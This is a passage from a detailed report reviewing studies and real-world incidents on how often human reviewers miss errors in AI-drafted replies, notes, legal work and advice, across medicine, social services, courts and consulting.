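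Other evidence suggests that frequent errors do little to protect people from automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their later suggestions wrong, and the radiologists still followed many of them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have led the radiologists to trust the later ones too much. Skitka's students expected the aid to fail more often than it did, but they still made automation bias errors. Goddard also cites studies in which people grew more complacent with less reliable systems, as long as the systems were not obviously bad. The rarity of errors plausibly affects people reviewing drafts, but the size of the effect is unknown.

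Released errors can fall even when the miss rate rises. Suppose a better model cuts the error rate from 10% to 2%, and the supervisor's miss rate doubles from 30% to 60%. Released errors fall from 30 per 1,000 drafts to 12, and even if she missed every error, only 20 would be released. But if the error rate fell only to 5% and the miss rate rose to 70%, released errors would rise to 35 per 1,000.

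The miss rate also takes longer to measure when errors are rare. To estimate it within about ten percentage points, an office needs around 100 wrong drafts that reached a supervisor. If two reach supervisors each day, the office has to regrade 5,000 drafts from 50 working days to find them. Planting errors is quicker, but if every fifth draft in the test contains one, supervisors will see errors ten times as often as in their normal work and may catch a larger share of them.

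## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong drafts

The third premise of the safety argument is that reviewers catch most of the remaining errors. In the experiment closest to review before release, the miss rate was about two-thirds. Biro and colleagues describe it in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physicians could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

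### Twenty physicians and four wrong drafts

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child who showed signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

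In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average physician missed 66.6% of the errors. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. At that miss rate, the office in the earlier example would release about 27 of its 40 wrong drafts per 1,000 questions.

The four errors were about equally hard to catch. Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each one, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. This is a little surprising, because two of the errors were false statements and two were missing warnings, which ought to be harder to notice. One explanation is that physicians could spot a missing warning by rereading the patient's message, which described the symptoms.

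Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each wrong draft without edits. More physicians than that missed each error, so at least four per error must have edited the draft and left the error in. An office that treats edits as evidence of checking would have counted those drafts as properly reviewed. In live pilots, too, clinicians almost always needed to change a draft before sending it, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

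After reviewing a set of drafts in which more than one in five was wrong, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of physicians who answered the same messages without drafts. The two-thirds miss rate therefore does not measure automation bias, since a physician who sent the outdated vaccination guidance may have already believed it. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less watchful because most of the drafts were sound, but they could not test this because every physician saw the same proportion of errors. A sample of twenty physicians is enough to show that most similar physicians would miss these errors, but the study used only four errors, too few to show how often physicians would miss others.

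### Caseworkers with good and bad suggestions

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included an unaided group and took place in a setting much like an advice office. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food benefit once known as food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about invented clients. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that government staff often make, and experienced SNAP auditors verified the answers.

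Thirty-one caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion with each one. The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the questions many times and collected right and wrong answers. With the auditors' help, they then chose the most helpful right answer to each question and, for 35 questions, the most plausible wrong one. By switching between the two, they could set a chatbot's accuracy at any of ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%. The suggestions had no citations, and the researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up.

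This table groups the ten levels into three. The average accuracy of the suggestions comes from the published group sizes:

| Range of suggestion accuracy | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of suggestions | Average accuracy of caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | – | 49.0% |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 63% | 57.1% |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 87% | 73.2% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 98% | 76.3% |

Even poor suggestions helped on average, because the questions were hard and the caseworkers often didn't know the answer. To find the effect of a single wrong suggestion, Gosciak and colleagues looked only at the 35 questions that ever carried one:

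| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% right | 72.9% right | 18.5% right |
| 4 easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| 11 medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| 20 hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the caseworkers gave a wrong answer 81.5% of the time. This is the closest figure to a miss rate, although it includes cases where they rejected the suggestion and then chose another wrong option. Without suggestions, they got 62% of the same questions wrong, so most of the errors would have occurred anyway, and the wrong suggestions raised the error rate by about 20 percentage points.

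The effect was much larger on easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75.0% to 29.7%. That comparison covers only four questions and probably overstates the fall. The researchers classed a question as easy if the unaided group had done well on it, so questions on which that group was lucky also counted as easy. Three other questions avoid this problem because the researchers chose them in advance and gave them to every caseworker. Average accuracy on these was 58.1% without suggestions and 24.7% with wrong ones, which is still a large fall.

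Caseworkers did worst when the right answer depended on the client's circumstances. For example, a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from her income only if she is older or disabled. On the four questions of this kind, unaided caseworkers were right 33.1% of the time, and caseworkers given wrong suggestions were right 6.9% of the time. A draft about Rent Support would make a similar error if it gave the general limit to a client with a disability supplement.

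Inattention explains little of the drop in accuracy. The researchers hid an instruction in the middle of the test to see who was reading carefully, and 37% of the caseworkers failed to follow it. Among those who followed it, wrong suggestions still cut accuracy from 39.0% to 20.6%.

The caseworkers also could not tell how good their chatbot was. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between the accuracy they perceived and the actual accuracy. They said they had followed about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. It depended more on the person, since caseworkers who had often agreed with earlier suggestions tended to keep agreeing.

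### Correct advice that caseworkers rejected

At every level in the first table, the caseworkers scored lower on average than the suggestions they were reading, so they would have scored higher on average by accepting every suggestion.

The gap between the chatbots' accuracy and the caseworkers' was widest with the best chatbots. Their suggestions were right about 98% of the time, but the caseworkers who saw them scored 76.3%. Of the roughly 24 wrong answers per 100, at most about two can have come from accepting a wrong suggestion. In the rest, the caseworker was shown the right answer and chose a different one. On hard questions, caseworkers scored only 65% even when every suggestion was correct.

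Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", because caseworkers' accuracy stopped keeping pace with the accuracy of the suggestions once the latter reached about 80%. They attribute the plateau to a lack of trust and consider it a much larger problem than the errors caused by wrong suggestions. They expect this difference to grow as chatbots improve.

The equation for released errors counts only drafts that were wrong to begin with, so it leaves out correct drafts that reviewers make wrong. An office also needs to know how often that happens. The rate is probably much lower for supervisors than for these caseworkers. A supervisor has to do extra work to replace a finished draft, and she can open the cited page first. The caseworkers had to choose an option for every question whether or not they agreed with the chatbot, and they could check its suggestion only against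 memory.

Nava, which develops technology for US public services, built the chatbot that inspired the experiment. The chatbot answered 85% of the experiment's multiple-choice questions correctly, which would put it in the middle group. Chen, Esposito and colleagues estimate in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that it improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40% in relative terms, from roughly 49% to 69%.

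The same report covers a 14-week pilot of the chatbot with 61 caseworkers in six organisations. About 65% of those with access used it, asking an average of 14 questions each, and use declined over time. The pilot measured use, satisfaction and effort, so it provides no evidence on whether caseworkers caught the chatbot's errors in their ordinary work.

### Physicians with training in AI

One possible remedy is to teach reviewers that AI makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

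In a summer 2025 experiment, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional reference sources and a recommendation from GPT-4o for each case. The recommendations were error-free for half of the physicians, but for the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

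Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

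These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the 14-point difference in first-choice accuracy comes entirely from the other half of the cases, where it would be about 29 points. Physicians who received the flawed advice would then have made the correct first-choice diagnosis in about 62% of those cases. This figure could be several points too high or too low, because the published averages don't show how difficult each case was.

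The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled when they are free to ignore the AI and consult other sources. It had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so the physicians with the flawed set may have done better or worse than they would have alone. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests a design meant to prompt more checking, using six cases and 72 physicians with AI training.

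Expertise in the subject may matter more than knowledge of AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggested diagnoses of rare blood diseases helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Much of the benefit disappeared when the model's output was biased.

### How a draft changes the reply

A draft can also influence a reviewer even if it contains no definite error. *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023) compared replies that oncologists wrote themselves with replies they edited from drafts. Six oncologists in Boston each wrote their own replies to 26 messages from invented cancer patients. They then edited GPT-4 drafts for 26 new messages, without knowing who or what had written the drafts.

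The replies oncologists wrote on their own averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Two physicians also classified the content of the replies. The edited replies closely resembled the drafts. Compared with the oncologists' own replies, they contained more education and self-care advice, and less often described an action the doctor would take or told the patient to come in. They also recommended urgent care less often, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

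Some of this may have helped patients, since a busy oncologist seldom has time to write 160 words of explanation. The loss of direct instructions is more worrying. An oncologist who would have told a patient to come in today might instead approve three paragraphs about managing symptoms at home, and that reply could delay treatment even if every sentence in it were accurate.

The drafts also made the oncologists' replies more alike. When two oncologists answered the same message by hand, their agreement on content was barely better than chance (average kappa 0.10). When both edited the same draft, it rose to 0.52. This improves consistency but makes a second reviewer less useful, because two people who start from the same draft are more likely to leave out the same thing.

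The oncologists judged 58% of the drafts acceptable as written and 7.7% (12 of 156) capable of causing severe harm or death if sent without edits. They edited the drafts they considered harmful more extensively, which shows that they acted on the dangers they saw. But nobody independently checked for dangers they had overlooked, so the study could not measure how often they missed one.

### Law students checking court files

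The best favourable evidence comes from *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues. A court can grant a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, as happens in more than nine out of ten debt cases in California. The court still has to check that the creditor's paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 100 default judgments that one California court had granted in debt cases. They found 37 cases that needed corrections before judgment, four in which the creditor should have received less, and four that the court should have rejected outright.

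The researchers built an assistant with GPT-4.1 that reads a case file, about 55 pages on average, and recommends whether to find each of seven requirements satisfied. For each requirement, it extracts relevant quotations and tables, discards any that a text search cannot find in the file, and writes its explanation from the rest. The user can click a citation to see the original page.

Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. They were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Students who had it were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. The published accuracy rates, averaged across the seven requirements, were 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone, and 93% for students with the assistant.

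Accuracy here reflects both accepting defective requirements and rejecting valid ones. Based on the published rates, students missed 24 of 105 defects without the assistant and 18 with it. They wrongly rejected about 155 valid requirements without it and about 85 with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from rejecting fewer valid requirements.

The gain in catching defects was also concentrated in one requirement, which limits the creditor to what it asked for in its original complaint. Students missed eight of 19 such defects without the assistant and one with it. On the other six requirements combined, they missed 16 without it and 17 with it. Some misses also reflect the study's time limit, because after ten minutes the software marked any requirement a student had not reached as satisfied. This would have added more misses for the unaided students, who were slower.

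Worledge and colleagues did not report separately what happened when the assistant was wrong. Students with the assistant made about 104 errors, and they would have made about 113 if they had accepted every recommendation. They may have corrected 20 of the assistant's errors and introduced 11 of their own, which would mean they missed 82% of the assistant's errors, or corrected 80 and introduced 71, which would mean they missed 29%. The researchers could calculate the actual percentage from their existing data.

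Even so, the students with the assistant did better on average and took less time than those without it. Worledge and colleagues think the comparison understates the benefit, because court staff may have only four minutes per case and are much less strict than the students were. In a sample of 100 requests for default judgment, the court rejected none for failing the audited requirements, although six had major defects. But court staff have far more experience than the students, who learned the task that day. The team plans a year-long study at the court.

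### Drafting questions about unemployment claims

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI drafting tool with eight adjudicators from Colorado's unemployment insurance agency. An adjudicator decides whether someone who has lost or left a job qualifies for payments. When the worker and the employer give different accounts, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. The tool suggested topics and drafted the questions, and the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to them.

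Because claims contain private information, the agency needed a model it could run on its own systems. The researchers used Llama-3 8B, a small, openly available model, and trained it on 46,000 past questionnaires. The adjudicators alternated between weeks with and without the tool and produced 788 questionnaires in total for old claims. Six senior staff members and quality reviewers then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing how the adjudicators had written them.

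The reviewers showed no clear preference between questionnaires written with the tool and those written without it. The tool saved an average of four seconds, which could easily be due to chance. All eight adjudicators still rated it useful. Two said it often helped them find new topics, and the reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with the tool to those they wrote without it. Their unaided work had been weaker than their colleagues', so the tool may help less skilled staff most.

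Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of over-reliance. The adjudicators left the model's first draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it almost entirely only 1% of the time. The quality reviewers strongly preferred the edited questionnaires to the model's unedited drafts, which is good evidence that the adjudicators improved the drafts. Biro's experiment measured only whether physicians removed four specific errors, so it provides no comparable evidence.

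This is weaker evidence that the reviewers caught mistakes, because the researchers did not plant errors or count those in the model's drafts. Questionnaires also seldom contain false statements, so the most serious fault would be a missing question that changes the outcome of the claim. A quality reviewer comparing two questionnaires might overlook that gap if both had it.

### The six studies compared

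Only Biro and colleagues report a miss rate in the strict sense. For the other studies, the last column of this table gives the nearest available measure:

| Study | Task and reviewers | How often the AI was wrong | Model | Miss rate or nearest measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Editing replies to patients; 20 primary care physicians | 4 of 18 drafts | Generative AI | 67% of errors missed |
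| Gosciak and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions on food benefits; 125 caseworkers | 0% to 47% of suggestions | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 81.5% of answers wrong after a wrong suggestion, 62% without one |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Diagnosing written cases; 44 physicians | 3 of 6 recommendations in one group, none in the other | GPT-4o | About 38% of flawed cases misdiagnosed, by the estimate above |
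| Chen and colleagues | Editing replies to cancer patients; 6 oncologists | 7.7% of drafts potentially very harmful, in the oncologists' own judgement | GPT-4 | None; edited replies resembled the drafts |
| Worledge and colleagues | Checking debt cases; 66 law students | About 7% of recommendations | GPT-4.1 | 17% of defects missed with the assistant, 23% without; no figure for the assistant's own errors |
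| Magesh and colleagues | Editing follow-up questions; 8 adjudicators | Not measured | Llama-3 8B, with extra training | None; 22% of drafts unchanged |

The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible, because a tool can improve the average answer even when reviewers miss most of its mistakes. Worledge and colleagues found that people do better with AI than without it, and the caseworker experiment had the same result. Biro and colleagues looked instead at what happens to the AI's errors.

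### How the designs affect the estimates

Planted errors can make a miss rate too high or too low, depending on which errors the researchers choose. If the real limit on a benefit is 12 hours a week, reviewers will probably catch a draft that says 160 more often than one that says 16. Gosciak and colleagues picked the most plausible wrong suggestions, which probably made their miss rate higher than it would be for an ordinary sample of a chatbot's mistakes. Their choice suits an office whose system declines uncertain questions, because the wrong drafts that remain also tend to be plausible.

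Planted errors are also more frequent than real ones, which may keep reviewers unusually alert. The caseworker experiment partly tests this. Caseworkers agreed with suggestions about as often in parts of the test with five to eight wrong ones as in parts with one or none. But the groups were small, and 45 questions may be too few for people to learn how often to expect a wrong suggestion.

A short session cannot show how a supervisor will behave after six months of good drafts. It can also change how carefully people work. In Colorado, adjudicators wrote questionnaires for the trial without AI, and the quality reviewers compared these with the ones the agency had originally sent. They preferred the new ones 56% of the time and the originals 26%. The trial's adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or free of the usual backlog, but they may also have taken more care because they knew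 their work would be assessed. Reviewers in other experiments may also take extra care, which would make their miss rates too low. People may instead take less care when nothing is at stake. The typical caseworker spent 37 seconds on a question, and no client would suffer from her answer.

Missing records have a clearer effect. A physician who replies to a real patient may remember her and can open her medical record, but a physician in a simulation has only the written case. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google during the test, although 63% of them used it at least once a day in their ordinary work. A supervisor with a link to the official guide should catch more errors than these caseworkers did, if she opens it. But the trained physicians in Pakistan could use reference sources and were still misled, so access alone does not solve the problem.

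Multiple-choice answers distort the results in several ways. The right answer is always on the screen, which makes an error easier to spot than it would be in a draft. The caseworker also has to choose something, whereas a supervisor can put a draft aside and ask a colleague. And with four or five options, someone who guesses will be right 20% to 25% of the time. Unaided caseworkers scored 22.4% on the hard questions, about what guessing would produce, so they had little knowledge that a wrong suggestion could override.

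On the easy questions, guessing explains only a small part of the fall in accuracy. Unaided caseworkers scored 75%, so if they either knew the answer or guessed at random, about 68% of them knew it. If wrong suggestions had misled only the guessers, accuracy would have stayed at about 68%. It fell to 29.7%, so more than half of the people who knew the answer apparently gave it up. The exact share depends on the labels and on four questions, but the fall is too large to be explained by lost guesses.

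### What a stronger model changes

Developers have since released much stronger models than any in these experiments. A new model would probably produce fewer harmful replies to cancer patients than GPT-4 did in 2023, and fewer wrong answers about food benefits than GPT-4o. That would lower the error rate among drafts, but the rate at which reviewers miss errors is separate and depends on the reviewer, the time she has and how visible the error is. Gosciak and colleagues set the frequency of wrong suggestions themselves so that their results would remain useful as models improved.

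A stronger model could still affect the miss rate indirectly. Its remaining errors may be subtler, and reviewers may stop checking after a long run of good drafts. But the model may also write more clearly and cite shorter passages, which would make errors easier to find. None of these experiments compared how well reviewers catch errors from weaker and stronger models, so it is unknown whether these effects would raise or lower the miss rate overall.

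Suppose a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 1% and the reviewer still misses two-thirds of the errors. Out of 1,000 drafts, she now catches about three errors instead of 33. If she also introduces a mistake into 1% of the 990 correct drafts, she adds about ten errors, and more wrong answers go out than if nobody had reviewed the drafts.

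## What happens in clinics, courts and offices

Hospitals, law firms and publishers rarely know how many errors their drafts contain, so records of real use seldom show what share of them reviewers caught. Researchers can measure this by planting a known number of errors. Records of real use can show how often people use AI drafts, how much they rewrite, and which errors came to light after release. They also cover people who were working with real patients and clients and had weeks or months to get used to the tool.

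### Drafts that clinicians passed over

Several large American health systems now offer clinicians AI drafts for patient messages. The clinician sees a draft beside the message and clicks to start from either the draft or a blank page. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, many of them simulations. In three live pilots with GPT-4, clinicians used about 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts.

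The 20% comes from a five-week pilot at Stanford in 2023 with 162 clinicians, reported in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024). It is the average of the clinicians' individual rates, so someone who answered three messages counts as much as someone who answered 300. Clinicians started from the draft in only about 14% of all replies for which one was available. The average rate was 15% for physicians and advanced practice staff in primary care, and 44% for clinical pharmacists.

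A draft counts as "used" here if the clinician clicked the button to start from it, even if she then deleted every word. In the pilot with 17.5% use, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. If the 2.6% is a share of all drafts, it is about one in seven of those they used.

The drafts did not save measurable time. At Stanford, the average reply took 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 during it, a difference that could easily be chance. In another pilot in the review by Hu and colleagues, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. They may have been checking the drafts, or they may have had more to read. Even so, among the 73 Stanford clinicians who completed surveys before and after, the average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100.

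Clinicians at a large Dutch hospital seemed keener on the drafts. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of the replies, but only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording. The American pilots would presumably have reported lower figures too if they had counted this way.

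In the Dutch study, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft typically spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for those who started from a blank page. But they also spent 53 seconds reading instead of 34, and the total was about two and a half minutes either way. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that their results imply safe use, but they did not count errors in the drafts or the replies.

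### What low use can mean

A clinician who ignores four drafts in five may be screening them carefully, or she may find them long-winded or irrelevant, or be able to type two lines faster than she can read a draft. Ignoring a wrong draft protects the patient whatever her reason, but it shows that she can recognise errors only if she was screening carefully.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. If clinicians use 200 drafts, chosen without regard to accuracy, about 20 of those will be wrong. They will have avoided the other 80 wrong drafts without detecting any errors. If the drafts become more pleasant to read and clinicians use 800, with no better judgement, about 80 wrong drafts will get through this first selection. If clinicians screened carefully, the drafts they used would contain a smaller share of errors than the drafts they ignored.

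A hospital could find out by having someone grade a sample of both kinds blind, but neither the Stanford nor the Dutch team did this. The Dutch figures suggest that the drafts' usefulness mattered more than the reviewers' vigilance. Neurologists began 95% of their replies from the draft and oncologists 21%, and it is hard to believe that one department was so much more careful than the other. All the specialties shared the same prompts, which probably suited some patients' questions better than others. The hospital had also instructed the model not to give medical advice, because of European rules on medical devices, and this may have made many drafts useless for medical questions.

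Low use may also be temporary. In the American pilot that began at 17.5%, use reached 35.8% in a follow-up period, after nurses had joined. All these pilots used GPT-4, and current models probably write drafts that clinicians would accept more often. That would reduce the protection that came from ignoring drafts.

### How much a clinician would rewrite

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger collection of 146,000 patient messages from Dartmouth, with the replies that clinicians sent. The researchers used 144,000 of these conversations for training. They had models draft replies to a few hundred test messages, and another model compared each draft with a clinician's own reply. The hospital does not allow the models on live messages, although a Dartmouth news article, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*,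 presents the work as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft responses.

Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much of each draft the clinician could keep and how much of her reply it already contained. With the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the averages were 20% and 43%, so on average she would have to delete four-fifths of the draft and still write more than half of her reply. The researchers combined the two numbers into a 26% reduction in editing. This result comes from 100 partly synthetic messages, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from using real ones with commercial models.

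The researchers estimated that using one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician would have saved only 24%, so a colleague's reply would need about as much rewriting as the machine's. Much of the rewriting must reflect differences in judgement and style, so a hospital can't take heavy editing as a sign that its reviewers are finding errors. The estimate also assumes that clinicians would turn every draft into the reply they would have written without it. The oncologists in the experiment by Chen and colleagues instead kept their edited replies close to the drafts.

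Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but without extra guidance or training, the small models that Seegmiller and colleagues ran at the hospital included such questions in 2% of drafts. This difference does bear on safety. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medicine, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who checked that draft sentence by sentence might have found nothing false in it and overlooked the missing question.

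### Notes from recorded visits

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note for the patient's record, which the physician then edits and signs. The physician can check the draft against her own memory of the visit, whereas a Caddy supervisor was not part of the conversation with the client.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts for errors. Of those drafts, 18% left out something the physicians would have included, and 11.5% contained something that nobody had said. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start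 aspirin for ankle pain.

The scribe's vendor supplied editing figures for 960 of the notes. Physicians changed 9% of the AI's words in the typical note and none in 143 notes (14.9%). Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Physicians may have reviewed many of the 143 untouched notes and found nothing to change. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, so even a perfectly careful group could have left far more than 15% alone. If the untouched notes had contained serious errors as often as the assessed drafts did, about eight of them would have had one. The real number is probably lower, since a physician has more reason to edit a bad draft. The 9% figure is neither reassuring nor alarming in itself, because a physician can rewrite half a note and leave a wrong dose in it, or fix the dose by changing one word.

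### Where the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% comes from

O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) give a more encouraging figure in *For the record*, a review of AI scribes for dentists. They write that human review reduces clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These numbers come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, and describe an older technology with two rounds of review.

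Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that physicians had dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript from the audio and compared all three versions with it. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect the patient's care.

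| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists cut the number of significant errors by 427, and the physicians cut it by another 20. About half of the 41 errors that reached the physicians were still there after they signed, which is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring a miss rate in routine work. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, and the physicians may have introduced some of the 21 remaining errors themselves. The result is still sobering, since each physician was reviewing her own words.

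Usually no transcriptionist corrects an AI scribe's draft. This study doesn't show what the physicians would have caught if they had received the software's text directly, with 468 significant errors instead of 41. They might have read the worse text more carefully. Many of the old software's mistakes, such as "cereal" for "serial", were also easier to see than a language model's, which read smoothly.

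Some errors were hard to see even then. One physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. O'Kane and colleagues note that omissions may be particularly hard to spot in AI notes too.

### A chatbot that sees the patient first

A randomised trial at two hospitals in western China provides better evidence of independence. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist either after talking to a chatbot or without it. The chatbot asked about symptoms and history and gave the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes after a chatbot interview, compared with 4.4 minutes without one.

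Tao and colleagues checked whether the 111 specialists were copying the chatbot by testing whether software could tell the notes for the two groups of patients apart. The software did little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's content.

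The test is weak evidence about whether specialists copied the chatbot's reports. In the chatbot groups, the reports agreed with the specialists' notes on 67% of diagnoses and 71% of test orders, and in much of the remainder the specialist had written nothing to compare. If the chatbot usually reached the conclusion the specialist would have reached anyway, copying would hardly change the notes. The test detects a general shift in what specialists write, so it would miss a specialist who adopted a wrong diagnosis once in 50 patients.

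The design favours independent judgement. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report and then examined the patient themselves. They also had to write their own notes, because the report was not a draft of one. Reviewers of a finished draft don't have these advantages.

### Invented cases in court filings

Courts provide most of the public evidence of failed review. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. By November 2026, it listed more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material. Most concerned people representing themselves, who often had no professional to check their work, but more than 800 involved licensed lawyers.

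In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case with some 42 inaccuracies, including citations that AI had invented. According to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*, the firm had policies and compulsory training on AI, but the people who prepared the motion did not follow the policies. A review then missed the false citations, and opposing lawyers found them. Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* adds that the motion also misquoted real authorities. The urgency of the motion may have left the reviewers little time.

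Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a federal case in Delaware in which one lawyer had little time to review a brief. He was the local counsel, who joins a case because the main lawyers come from elsewhere, and on paper he was an additional reviewer. He told the court that he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its invented authorities anyway. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules and fined only the other two.

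*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in a Delaware state court. In January 2026, the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained made-up quotations and legal propositions. A day later, the opposing lawyer admitted having reworked the brief with AI and not checked the citations. The lawyer's replacement brief no longer presented the invented passages as quotations, but it still described the cases falsely.

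### Published reports and papers

Consulting firms have had similar trouble with reports published under their own names. In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero examined the report's 45 citations in *Chasing the Hallucinations* and found that only five pointed accurately to real sources. Most of the others had garbled titles or authors, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero compared the other 33 with the claims they accompanied and judged that 12 supported the claim, seven supported part of it and 14 did not support it. For example, the report cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway uses AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI.

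GPTZero sells software that detects such errors, so it has an interest in finding them. But Transport for London, the UK's National Health Service, the bank UBS and Swiss Federal Railways told the Financial Times that KPMG's report described their AI projects inaccurately, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026, about eight months after publishing it.

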